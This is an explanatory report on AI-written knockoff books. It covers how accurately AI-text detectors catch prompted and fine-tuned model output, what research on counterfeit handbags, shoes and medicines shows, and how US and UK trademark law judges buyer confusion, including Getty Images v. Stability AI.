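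In the style experiment, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers counted a text as flagged only when its score passed 0.9, so a lower threshold might have caught more.

The likely explanation is that detectors recognize a chatbot's style more than machine authorship itself. Developers first train a "base" model to continue any kind of text, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had both versions of the same models continue the same human-written openings at matched lengths. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of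 the base models'. Fine-tuning on a novelist's books probably works similarly, by replacing the assistant's habits with the novelist's.

The expert readers also disliked those habits. In the prompted condition, the higher Pangram's AI score for an excerpt, the less the experts liked it, partly because such excerpts contained more clichés. This link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. A seller who fine-tunes a model to please readers therefore also escapes the detector.

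### Missed texts and false accusations

The best detectors now very rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which is not a specialized detector, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that an older version of Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT.

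Earlier tools did far worse. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recalls a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% as AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%. The detectors were flagging plain, predictable wording, so AI help made the essays look more human.

Many of the available AI-text detectors are weak, and their published scores may not hold up. Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The developers of Fast-DetectGPT reported 0.99, but *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) cites three later groups that measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. The paper also tested 15 existing detectors beside its own, with scores from 0.52 to 0.91,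 and cites incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which detectors led to false accusations or contradicted each other. Some students now add typos to their own essays to avoid suspicion.

Fiction writers run a similar risk. In May 2026, critics accused a writer of using AI for a story entered in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation did not stand, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta's method was only a few months early, because the newest models have become good at detecting AI writing. Even so, a chatbot in May could not have been as reliable as the later models that researchers tested.

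Keeping false flags this rare can make a detector miss most of the text from a particular model. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions each rewrite 4,000 human abstracts, and sent 400 of each version's rewrites to Pangram 3.3.2. The detector labeled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta. The miss rate did not simply rise with newer models, so a user can't predict it from a release date. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a similar gap just after the release of GPT-5.4, when Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as human. A later version of the detector did much better, probably after training on the new model's output.

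Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, one for each of the 23 versions, and flagged an abstract if any of the detectors did. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### The limit set by overlap

No amount of engineering can remove some of these errors. Schnell imagines a detector that knows exactly how likely every possible text is to come from a person and how likely it is to come from an AI. If the two sources are equally common, the best this detector can do is choose the likelier one each time. It will still be wrong whenever the less likely source produced the text. Its average error is

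½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. It is 0 when people and the AI produce every text with the same probability, and 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, the perfect detector is wrong 5% of the time. At 0.2, it is wrong 40% of the time, and at 0 it is guessing.

Fine-tuning on one author's books brings the two sets of probabilities closer together, and the gap between them limits how well any detector can work. We can't tell from the formula how close they have come. Pangram's 3% could mean that the texts are almost indistinguishable, or that the detector was never trained on texts of that kind. Better training could fix only the second problem. More text also helps, because it can only add evidence. A whole novel from a fine-tuned model may therefore be easier to detect than a 450-word excerpt, but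 the published experiment doesn't show this.

Schnell also points out that a detector has only the finished text, whereas the questioner in Alan Turing's imitation game could keep asking questions. Like the questioner, a publisher can ask an author for drafts and notes or talk through a chapter, but a shopper can't.

### Relying on a detector

If one of the best current detectors flags a long text, a publisher has strong evidence that AI produced some of the prose. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a human wrote it all. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 books are imitations written by fine-tuned models, and that a detector catches 3% of them and flags no human work. It flags six books and passes the other 994, of which 194 are imitations. Passing the detector therefore lowers the chance that a book is an imitation only from 20% to 19.5%.

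Some institutions already act on software flags alone. In 2026, NeurIPS, a major AI conference, worked with Pangram to screen one category of papers and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. If the false-flag rate were one in 5,000, fewer than one wrongful rejection would be expected. But that rate comes from edited abstracts in a prestigious journal, and it may be higher for people who write in a second language or use a program to polish their sentences.

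*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses the same detector, running Pangram 3.3 on each book chapter by chapter, and reports that it misses only 0.14% of AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno found much higher miss rates, but they tested short abstracts that a model had rewritten from human originals, which are harder to detect than chapters generated from scratch. Even so, their results suggest that a detector-based count is more likely to be too low than too high, and that it would leave out most books written by a model that escapes detection, as the fine-tuned models did in 2025. Counts may also change from year to year partly because sellers have switched to a model whose text the detector often misses.

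A detector also checks only for AI-generated text. It can't show whether the named author wrote a book or agreed to its sale, which buyers may also care about. It would pass a forgery by a hired human writer, and it could flag an authorized book whose author openly used AI for parts of it.

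## What does research on counterfeit goods show?

Research on counterfeit goods addresses a question that AI detectors leave open, which is whether a product comes from the maker it names. Experiments with handbags, logos and medicines show that people often miss a good fake when they can examine only the product. Market studies show that fakes reduce sales of some authentic products but can raise sales of others. They also show that one trustworthy seller can improve a market where buyers can't test the goods. Some of these effects depend on features that books lack, such as a logo that other people notice.

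### Can buyers spot a fake by looking?

Renee Richardson Gosline of the MIT Sloan School of Management showed consumers two dozen photographs of expensive handbags, some authentic and some counterfeit. The bag sat on a shelf in half of the photographs, and a person carried it in public in the other half. *The real thing?* (Dizikes, 2009) reports the answers of people who owned authentic luxury goods.

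| What the owners had seen | Confidence in telling real from fake (out of 7) | Average price they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| No photographs yet | 6.2 | $786 |
| Bags on a shelf | 3.1 | $403 |
| People carrying bags | 6.1 | $783 |

The owners' comments suggest that they judged from the person and the setting whether someone like that would own the real thing. These figures measure how sure people felt, and a confident owner could still be wrong, since anyone can carry a good fake. Book shoppers have no such person to look at. The nearest equivalents are the author's portrait and the reviews, and a seller can invent both.

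In *When should I trust my gut?*, Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012) had 239 undergraduates judge ten Coach and Louis Vuitton handbags, five real and five fake, by sight, without touching them. One group had five seconds per bag and was told to go with their first impression. The other group spent two minutes listing features to check, such as stitching and color, and then had 30 seconds per bag. The researchers counted anyone who owned more than three bags by the two brands as an expert.

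Experts beat novices at spotting counterfeit bags when both judged at a glance, but not when both worked from a list. According to Medical Xpress' *In decision-making, it might be worth trusting your gut* (2012), experts did about as well on average with either method, so the result doesn't mean an owner should stop looking after five seconds. Owning the bags may teach people something they can't easily turn into a checklist. A devoted reader may have a similar feel for an author's voice, though it didn't help Karan Mahajan identify Vauhini Vara's passages.

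Some knockoffs depend on a slightly misspelled name, such as "Joana Stern." Pathak, Velasco and Calvert (2019), in *Implicit and Explicit Identification of Counterfeit Brand Logos based on Logotype Transposition*, measured how often people notice such changes in famous logos. They rearranged letters in 12 brand names, including Nike, Ferrari and Heineken, and showed each real or altered logo to US online workers for up to three seconds. The 59 participants in the analysis accepted 32% of the fakes as real when one or two letters had moved, 12% when three or four had, and 5% when five or six had. They wrongly rejected about 5% of the real logos.

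Those participants knew that some logos were fake, and their only task was to look for them. Shoppers often look at a product on a shelf for only half a second, according to research that Pathak and colleagues cite. In their own further experiments, people were worse at telling fake logos from real ones when they processed them automatically, and the first and last letters of a name were especially important. The misspelling "Joana" keeps the first and last letters of "Joanna." Most authors' names are also much less familiar than Nike's, so a slightly altered name in an online bookshop may be easier to overlook than the altered logos were.

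### Self-reports and test purchases

Surveys record how often people say fakes have fooled them, but don't measure how well people can spot fakes. In Michigan State University's *MSU survey*, nearly seven in ten people said that sellers had deceived them into buying a counterfeit online at least once in the past year. Other surveys give much lower figures. Pathak and colleagues cite a range of 17% to 21% for consumers who admit having bought a counterfeit by mistake. In Yi Qian's interviews with shoppers in China, 40% said that they or their friends had bought fakes unintentionally (Qian 2012, *Brand Management and Strategies Against Counterfeits*).

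People can report only the fakes they later recognized, so these surveys leave out every deception that fully succeeded. Some respondents may also say they were deceived when they suspected the goods were fake. The Michigan State researchers found that enjoying the hunt for counterfeits was the strongest predictor of buying them, which suggests that some buyers knew what they were getting. Frequent buyers of counterfeits felt vulnerable to the risks but were confident that they could recognize fakes, and the survey didn't test whether they could.

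A Dutch survey, *Lessons from Lies* (Pfeuffer, van Berlo and colleagues, 2025), has a similar weakness. It asked 916 adults to recall an advertisement for a counterfeit product, and 70% said they had recognized it as counterfeit when they saw it. People who never found out that an advertised product was counterfeit had no such advertisement to recall, so the 70% figure does not account for them. Each extra point on the researchers' scale of experience with misleading advertising raised the odds of reported recognition by only 2%.

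Test purchases avoid the problem because the brand owner examines each item. *Intellectual Property* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes buying 47 items undercover from outside sellers on five popular shopping websites. The brand owners identified 20 as counterfeit. These were all 13 Urban Decay cosmetics, six of nine Yeti travel mugs and one of ten phone chargers. None of the 15 pairs of Nike shoes were fake. GAO chose kinds of products that customs officers often seize, not a random sample, so the result doesn't show what share of online goods are fake.

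Customer ratings did not help in avoiding the fakes. GAO received both counterfeit and authentic items from sellers rated below 70% positive and from sellers rated as high as 100%. The label on one mug misspelled "Austin, TX" and "Made in China," but a customer would see that only after paying. GAO also reports that counterfeiters have moved from street stalls and flea markets to mainstream websites, where they can post photos of the authentic product and charge nearly its full price.

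### Why anyone buys a fake on purpose

A counterfeiter who fools buyers profits from a reputation that another company built by selling good products over time. It is harder to explain why people knowingly buy counterfeits. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*, point out that an honest maker of cheap watches can offer the same quality as a counterfeiter without copying a logo or risking seizure. They conclude that the label must be worth something to the buyer, because onlookers take the watch for the real thing.

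In their model, a shopper compares an authentic watch, a counterfeit, and an unbranded watch of the same low quality as the counterfeit:

- Authentic watch: H + S − p
- Counterfeit: L + S − q
- Unbranded watch: L − a

Suppose a counterfeit watch has the same label as the authentic watch but is only as useful as an unbranded one. The label's prestige then makes no difference to the choice between the authentic watch and the counterfeit, and a shopper prefers the authentic watch if its extra quality is worth more than its extra price. A shopper prefers the counterfeit to the unbranded watch if the label's prestige is worth more than the difference in price. If an unbranded watch costs $20 and a counterfeit $35, only people who value the label at more than $15 will buy the counterfeit.

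Prestige falls as more people wear the label, so each counterfeit harms the owners of authentic watches. But counterfeits also let some people buy the prestige without paying for quality they don't want. Seizing counterfeits raises their price. If the authorities seize a share φ of the counterfeits and each costs b to make, sellers break even only at a price of b/(1 − φ). With a 20% seizure rate, a watch that costs $28 to make has to sell for $35, so buyers pay for the watches that the authorities destroy. Grossman and Shapiro therefore find that stricter enforcement doesn't always leave a country better off, although it does if all consumers value prestige equally and policing costs nothing.

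### Counterfeit shoes in China

Counterfeiters prefer brands that already sell well, so comparing the sales of copied brands with those of other brands gives a misleading picture of how counterfeits affect sales. Qian (2011), in *Counterfeiters*, instead used a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Around 1995, after a series of accidents involving food, drugs, gas and other products, China's product quality agency moved its resources toward hazardous goods. This shift, which shoe sales did not cause, cut footwear's share of the agency's monitoring resources from about 11% to 2%, and counterfeit shoes flooded the market.

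Qian also needed a reason some brands were counterfeited more than others that was unrelated to their popularity. Brands with good relationships at the agency got more help against counterfeiters. Qian measured those relationships by the number of working days a brand waited for a quality certificate. Waits were shorter when managers and officials had overlapping schooling or work experience. After 1995, counterfeiters were more likely to start copying brands with long waits. Using waiting time as an instrumental variable in this way works only if it affects sales solely through counterfeiting. Qian found almost no correlation between waiting time and a brand's size, sales, quality or costs, but the assumption could still fail if friendly officials helped brands in other ways.

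The data cover 31 brands from 1993 to 2004, with low, medium and high-end lines that cost about $17, $27 and $43 a pair on average. Counterfeits raised unit sales of existing high-end lines by about 63% and cut those of low-end lines by about 53%. Sales of medium lines did not clearly change. Qian estimates that counterfeits account for 29% of the growth in the value of high-end sales in those years.

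Qian explains the split by two opposing effects. Counterfeits make more people aware of a brand, but they also replace some purchases of the real product. Counterfeiters copied expensive and cheap lines alike in poor materials such as synthetic leather, and some charged only a quarter of the authentic price. Such a shoe is a fairly good substitute for a $17 pair but a poor one for $43 boots. The two effects therefore produced a net gain for high-end lines and a net loss for low-end lines. The benefit was greatest for high-fashion shoes, shoes for young customers, and the high-end lines of brands that were not yet well known.

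Gosline's interviews with hundreds of people who had knowingly bought fake luxury goods also suggest that buying a fake can lead to buying the real thing. Within two years, 46% of them had bought the authentic version of the same product, according to Dizikes. The figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many would have bought the authentic product without first buying the fake.

Qian (2008), in *Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters*, found that shoe brands with less government protection responded to counterfeits by developing new products, doing their own policing, taking over retail shops, and charging prices high enough to signal that their shoes were authentic. These measures raised the prices of authentic shoes and reduced counterfeit sales.

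A model in Qian's 2012 paper shows why competition from a bad fake can lead a company to improve its product. Suppose the customer willing to pay the most would pay $100 for an ordinary shoe and $200 for a better one, with other customers spread evenly down to zero. The ordinary shoe costs nothing to make and the better one costs $60. Without counterfeits, the company earns $25 per potential customer from the ordinary shoe and $24.50 from the better one, so it sells the ordinary shoe for $50. If a counterfeiter then openly sells a shoe worth half as much as the ordinary one, the company earns about $16.70 per potential customer from the ordinary shoe and $18.10 from the better one, because the better shoe faces less competition from the fake. The company switches to the better shoe and charges about $116.

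A high price for the authentic product can also help buyers spot fakes that are passed off as real. Some customers can recognize counterfeits and will buy them only if they are cheap. If there are enough of these customers, a counterfeiter earns more by selling to them at a low price than by matching the authentic price and fooling everyone else. Customers who can't recognize counterfeits can then take the low price as a warning. A company's own shops also help, because customers who buy there don't have to recognize fakes. Qian lists holograms as another possible signal, though counterfeiters can try to copy such marks, as the maker of GAO's fake phone charger did with a safety mark.

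### A trusted seller in Uganda

Shoe buyers can see when a pair falls apart, but a patient may never learn whether a malaria pill was real. In rural Uganda, most people diagnose malaria themselves, and other illnesses cause similar fevers. Someone may get better after taking a fake pill, or stay ill after taking a real one for the wrong disease.

In *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether buyers could tell fake drugs from authentic ones by looking. Ten surveyors inspected packs and pills from local stores, knowing only the overall share of fakes among them. Their judgments explained 3% of the variation in actual quality. Price was little help either, because fake and authentic drugs sold for similar amounts.

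The researchers then studied what happened when an honest competitor arrived. They worked with Living Goods, a nonprofit, and its partner BRAC in 99 villages. In 49 of these, chosen at random, a local saleswoman began selling authentic malaria drugs for about 20% to 30% less than the usual price. About a year later, undercover shoppers in both groups of villages bought a dose from each drug store that had the drugs in stock. A handheld scanner compared the pills' chemical fingerprint with that of an authentic sample.

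In the villages without a saleswoman, 37% of these stores sold fakes. A saleswoman's presence cut that share by more than half. The remaining stores also charged about 16% less, and households were about 20% less likely to think the nearest store sold fakes. The shoppers found the drugs in only 93 stores, too few to show how much of the improvement came from stores switching to authentic drugs rather than no longer selling malaria drugs.

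Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues think that the honest seller made it easier for people to judge the quality of the drugs. If a village has one store and only some of its customers recover, the drugs may be fake or many of the customers may not have had malaria. If there are two sellers and one's customers recover more often, the drugs are the likely reason, because both groups live with the same mix of illnesses. A store next to an honest seller therefore risks exposure if it sells fakes. In the researchers' model, a profit-seeking competitor would have less effect, since two stores that both sell fakes have equally poor results. The experiment didn't test this prediction, or whether the seller's honesty would have worked without the low price.

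People also have to draw the right conclusion from what they see. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing Market Forces to Fight Fake Drugs*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that drug quality improved less in villages where many people had false beliefs about the causes of malaria.

### What carries over to books

E-books give their owners almost nothing to show off. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, if a brand gives its owner no status (S is zero), nobody will knowingly pay more for a counterfeit than for an unbranded product of the same quality. A seller who puts a false author's name on an e-book therefore has to deceive buyers to profit from the name. Under the model, readers can still knowingly buy summaries or imitations of an author's style, because they may want the text itself.

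The advertising effect that helped expensive Chinese shoes is also likely to be weak for books, because strangers rarely see what is on someone's e-reader. The effect also needs a clearly better authentic product for newly interested customers to buy. Cheap materials kept counterfeit shoes well below the quality of the best authentic ones, whereas readers often preferred short passages by fine-tuned models to the work of skilled human imitators. If imitations of whole books become that good, they will compete with the original much as counterfeits competed with the $17 shoes. Earlier research on digital copying is mixed. Qian cites several studies in which music piracy reduced sales, one that found the opposite, and another in which illegal copying raised income from live performances. An author who gives paid talks might similarly gain from copies, but probably not from a bad book falsely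 sold under their name.

Copying a text costs almost nothing, which weakens the defenses that worked for shoes. An author can write a better book, but a counterfeiter can copy it just as cheaply. Removing knockoffs may not deter sellers much either. If a knockoff costs $5 to prepare and a shop removes nine out of ten before any copies sell, the seller must earn $50 from the tenth to break even, by the same formula as for seized watches. About a dozen sales of a $9.99 e-book would cover that.

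A high price is a weak sign that a book is authorized, because the signal works only if many buyers can recognize a fake themselves, and most readers can't. Readers can avoid the problem by buying directly from an author or publisher, just as shoppers can buy from a shoe company's own shop. A trustworthy bookshop could also put pressure on its rivals by giving readers better books to compare with theirs. But Ugandan patients could learn something about their medicine from who recovered, whereas enjoying a knockoff gives a reader no comparable evidence about who wrote it. A trusted shop is therefore more likely to drive out bad knockoffs than good ones.

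Among physical goods, counterfeit printed textbooks are the closest case to synthetic knockoffs. In 2018 a federal jury in New York awarded the publishers Cengage, McGraw-Hill, Pearson and John Wiley & Sons about $34 million in a case against the textbook distributor Book Dog Books and related defendants over counterfeit copies, so fakes had reached the ordinary book trade. Few students buy a textbook for prestige, and publicity matters little because they already know which title their course requires. A counterfeit therefore probably replaces a sale of an authentic copy, new or used. The student still gets the right text, and the signs of forgery are in the paper, binding and print. Those signs can be hard to spot, as with the fake copies of *Liturgy of the Ordinary* that only a publishing professional could identify. A buyer of a synthetic knockoff gets a different text from the one the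 author wrote, and an e-book has no paper or binding to check.

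## When does the law treat buyers as confused?

US trademark law treats buyers as confused when a substantial number of reasonably careful shoppers would probably mistake who made, sponsored or approved a product. This test is called likelihood of confusion. A book sold under the name of an author who had nothing to do with it can meet the test. Concealing that a machine wrote a book usually doesn't, because the buyer's mistake is about how the book was made.

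### The test and its factors

A trademark is a word, name or design that shows buyers where a product comes from. Under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, the owner of a mark can sue over a use that is likely to cause confusion, even without proof that anyone was actually confused. But the Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a consumer misled into buying a disappointing product can't sue under the Act. Misled readers therefore have to rely on refunds, consumer protection law, or a lawsuit by the author.

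Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for judging confusion, but the lists overlap heavily. The court that covers California and Washington state, where Apple and Amazon have their headquarters, uses eight factors from a 1979 case between the makers of Slickcraft and Sleekcraft boats. Seven of them matter for the imitation of Joanna Stern's *I Am Not a Robot* credited to "Joana Stern."

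| Factor | The "Joana Stern" imitation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the marks | One letter missing from the name, and the same title |
| Closeness of the products | Both are books |
| Sales channels | The same online shop |
| Care that buyers take | Probably little, since most of the imitations cost $9.99 |
| Strength of the original mark | A known journalist, but a newly published book |
| The seller's intent | Hard to explain as a coincidence |
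| Actual confusion | Not required, though complaints from misled buyers would help |

The eighth factor, whether one company is likely to expand into the other's market, is irrelevant when both already sell books. Courts weigh the factors rather than count them. Similarity usually matters most, and clear evidence of intent to deceive can settle a close case. Stern would have a strong claim if she could show that readers already connected her name with her work. But she would have to find the seller, whose identity the shop might not disclose, and a lawsuit would cost far more than most knockoffs earn.

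### How lawyers measure confusion

Companies in trademark disputes often hire experts to survey likely buyers. National Law Review's *Measuring Likelihood of Confusion* (2026) names two commonly accepted formats, Eveready and Squirt. The Eveready format comes from a 1976 case in which Union Carbide, which sold Eveready batteries and flashlights, sued a company that used the name "Ever-Ready" on similar products. Interviewers showed people the other company's lamp and asked who put it out, why they thought so, and what else the same company made. More than half mentioned products such as batteries. Hardly anyone could name Union Carbide, but the answers were still evidence of confusion because buyers only have to believe that two products share a source.

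The Squirt survey is named after a 1980 case about the soft drinks Squirt and Quirst. As Isaacson and Botner describe it, respondents see both parties' marks in conditions that resemble shopping, then say whether they think the two are connected. Lawyers tend to use Eveready surveys when people already know the original mark and Squirt surveys when they may not. An Eveready survey would find little confusion about a first-time author, because few respondents would have heard of the author. A Squirt survey would suit that author better if the shop's search results show the original and the knockoff side by side.

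Both formats need a control group because some people guess and others give a famous name whatever they see. Suppose researchers show 200 likely buyers the "Joana Stern" cover, and 32% say that the journalist Joanna Stern wrote the book. Another 200 see a control cover with the same title but different colors and an unrelated author's name, and 14% still name Stern. The net confusion attributed to the copied colors and near-miss name is 32 − 14 = 18%. With these group sizes, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%.

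US courts have no fixed cutoff for how much confusion is enough. They have generally treated net confusion above about 25% as strong evidence and results around 15% as some support, especially alongside other evidence. Figures below 10% tend to count against the claim. In 1976, an appeals court found 15% significant when a restaurant used the name of Beefeater gin. In 1983, the same court counted a 7.6% result against Kraft, the maker of Miracle Whip, in a dispute over a dressing called Yogowhip. The 18% in the example would therefore help Stern but probably wouldn't win the case alone.

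The choice of control can change the outcome. If the researchers had kept Stern's blue, yellow and red on the control cover, perhaps 24% of respondents would have named her, and net confusion would have fallen to 8%. A control should keep everything the seller was free to use and remove only the disputed elements. Stern has no exclusive right to her title, so both covers should carry it. The two sides would probably disagree about whether the seller was free to use her colors.

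Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* that the usual survey designs also hide how uncertain consumers are. They tested three leading formats, including Eveready and Squirt, in a series of experiments. A respondent who is sure that Stern wrote the knockoff can count the same as one who faintly suspects it, though only the first may be ready to buy without checking.

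The control group partly addresses this by removing guesses that people would make about either cover, but it doesn't remove doubt that the disputed cover itself creates. How much this doubt matters probably depends on the price, since someone may buy a $9.99 e-book on a weak hunch but check the seller before spending $800 on a handbag. DeRosia's *Fixing Ever-Ready* uses four studies to test the Eveready method and then proposes ways to repair and standardize it. Both lines of research support improving the surveys, and neither shows that courts would do better without them.

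### When a name or title is a trademark

A personal name works as a trademark only once buyers associate it with a particular source of goods, which is known as secondary meaning. The US Trademark Office registers an author's name only for a series of works, and it asks for evidence that readers treat the name as a brand. In 2005 its appeal board refused to register "Fern Michaels," a romance writer's pen name that had appeared on dozens of books, because there was too little evidence that readers saw it as a brand.

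Few authors have registered their names as trademarks, according to the lawyer David Boag in Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* (2023). Jane Friedman began working with a lawyer to register hers after Amazon rejected her complaint, partly because registration would let her use Amazon's "brand registry" for trademark owners. The Lanham Act also protects unregistered marks, so in this respect Amazon required more than a court would have.

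The title of a single book can't be registered as a trademark in the US. Courts treat a title as a description of the book, and once the copyright expires, anyone may publish the text and will need its title to sell it. The name of a series can be a trademark. A single title can gain some protection in court if the public comes to associate it with one source, but that takes time and sales, and knockoffs often appear within days of publication. The knockoff of Andrew Shaffer's cat coloring book went on sale before the original.

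Sellers also have some freedom to use a real person's name in a title. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the dancer Ginger Rogers objected to Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. An appeals court ruled for the filmmakers because the title was relevant to the film and didn't explicitly mislead people about who had made it. In a 2023 case about a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle, the Supreme Court ruled that this protection doesn't apply when a seller uses someone's mark as a brand for its own product. *The Biography of Kashmir Hill* is probably permitted, since its title names its subject and its cover credits someone else. Listing "Joana Stern" as the author is much closer to using a name as a brand.

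### What *Dastar* leaves to copyright

In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court limited trademark claims over uncredited copying. Fox had let the copyright lapse on its television series about the Second World War. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them, and sold them as its own product without crediting the original. Fox argued that this misled buyers about the origin of the videos. The Court ruled that "origin" in the Lanham Act means the producer of the physical goods for sale, which was Dastar, not the creator of the content. Otherwise, trademark law could protect a work forever after its copyright had expired.

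After *Dastar*, a writer has little chance of winning a trademark claim when someone sells her material under another name. Andrew Lawler recognized his magazine features in books by "Blake Whiting," and a chatbot imitated J. Bree's style in a novel by Lena McDonald. Neither Lawler nor Bree could easily claim under the Lanham Act that readers were confused about where the content came from. They would have to rely on copyright law, which protects an author's wording but not facts, ideas or style. Stephanie Land and Sarah Kendzior have better copyright claims because the supposed biographies of them reworded or reproduced their sentences.

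The ruling doesn't cover the opposite wrong, putting a real author's name on work that isn't hers. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld Stephen King's objection to advertising *The Lawnmower Man* as his film, because he had no part in the screenplay or the production. It let the producers keep a credit saying the film was based on his short story. The fakes credited to Friedman and Eric Topol resemble that case. The two authors' claim would be false endorsement, which occurs when a seller uses a person's identity in a way likely to make buyers think the person produced or approved the product. Someone who isn't well known may struggle to show that buyers would recognize the name.

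The right of publicity is a state-law right against unauthorized commercial use of a person's name or likeness. It usually doesn't require confusion, so a printed disclaimer may not protect a seller. But its scope varies widely by state. Courts also generally allow the use of a name in works about the person, so the right would help Topol much more than Hill.

None of these claims concerns whether AI wrote the text. A false author biography or a claim that "a historian" wrote the book may count as false advertising, but only someone whose sales or reputation it harmed could bring a private suit under the Lanham Act. A reader who objects only to undisclosed AI text would have to rely on consumer protection law, and it isn't clear that a seller breaks that law by saying nothing.

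### Confusion before and after the sale

The Lanham Act originally referred to confused "purchasers," but Congress deleted the word in 1962. *Plenary Session* (Tushnet, 2014) records a scholar calling the remaining standard flexible and slippery. Courts have since recognized confusion at stages other than the purchase.

Some courts accept a claim when confusion attracts shoppers, even if they realize their mistake before paying. Someone might search for Joanna Stern's book, click on an imitation, notice the wrong name, and buy it anyway. The claim is weaker when the page labels its products clearly. A watch company sued Amazon because searches for its watches returned only competitors' products. In 2015, an appeals court ruled for Amazon because each result showed the maker's name and a photograph. This reasoning protects a shop that lists "Finn Tech" beside Stern, but it is less persuasive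 when the imitation's name is one letter away from the original. It also depends on buyers recognizing that the other name isn't the author's.

Confusion after the sale usually concerns onlookers. The buyer of a $35 imitation watch knows what it is, but people who see it may think it is real, and the trademark owner can sue over their mistake. This kind of confusion matters for goods people buy for status, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, but has little relevance to e-books. With books, a reader may instead blame the real author for a poor fake and skip her next book, as could have happened with the fakes on Friedman's Goodreads profile. That reader was already confused when buying, so an ordinary confusion claim covers the sale, and the lost goodwill is part of the damage.

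### Watermarks in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales applied the confusion test to the output of an AI model. Getty Images, a photo agency, marks its online pictures with the watermarks "Getty Images" and "iStock." Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on large numbers of Getty's pictures and sometimes produced images with distorted copies of the watermarks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case on November 4, 2025.

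Stability argued that a stray watermark in an image wasn't a use of a trademark, because it didn't affect the mark's role of guaranteeing where goods come from. The judge disagreed and held that the average consumer would see the watermark as a commercial message from Stability, according to Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. She also refused to shift responsibility to the user who typed the prompt, the newsletter Real Safety reports.

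English law judges confusion from the viewpoint of the average consumer, a reasonably observant buyer of the goods. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge in that case recognized three kinds of average consumer: technically skilled people who downloaded the model, developers who used it through Stability's platform, and members of the public who typed prompts into its website. The judge considered how each group would interpret a watermark and found that some consumers could think Getty and Stability had a commercial connection, such as a license.

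Three rules in the Trade Marks Act 1994 then gave different results:

- **Identical marks on identical goods, section 10(1).** Getty won on some iStock watermarks. This rule doesn't require proof of confusion, but a badly blurred mark may not count as identical.
- **Similar marks with likely confusion, section 10(2).** Getty also won on some watermarks that were highly similar to its marks. The judge gave weight to how distinctive Getty's names were.
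- **Marks with a reputation, section 10(3).** This rule covers unfair advantage or damage to a mark even without confusion. Getty lost.

Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls the trademark infringement historic and extremely limited. It concerned only versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, and the judge declined to rule on passing off, the English claim for misrepresenting goods as someone else's. In December 2025 she refused Stability permission to appeal over the trademarks. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she allowed Getty to appeal her finding on whether the model itself was an infringing copy. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending. Getty had dropped its main copyright claim during the trial, so the court never decided whether training on its pictures was lawful.

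The case has limited value for authors, because Getty won only where its marks were visible in the output, and a language model that imitates an author's voice doesn't reproduce a trademark. When a real name appears on a knockoff book, the seller has usually put it there, so the seller would be the natural target of a trademark claim.

### Market dilution: harm without confusion

Copyright offers a possible claim that doesn't depend on buyers being confused. Under the theory of market dilution, human authors lose sales because AI produces so many competing books, even if every buyer knows what they are buying. This theory differs from trademark dilution, which protects famous marks from losing their distinctiveness. Beebe, Germano and colleagues found in *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and in the Lab* that the surveys experts use to prove trademark dilution use the wrong control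 and are invalid.

Market dilution is an argument raised in lawsuits against AI developers over their use of copyrighted books as training data. The developers rely on fair use, a US defense that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The dilution argument concerns this last factor.

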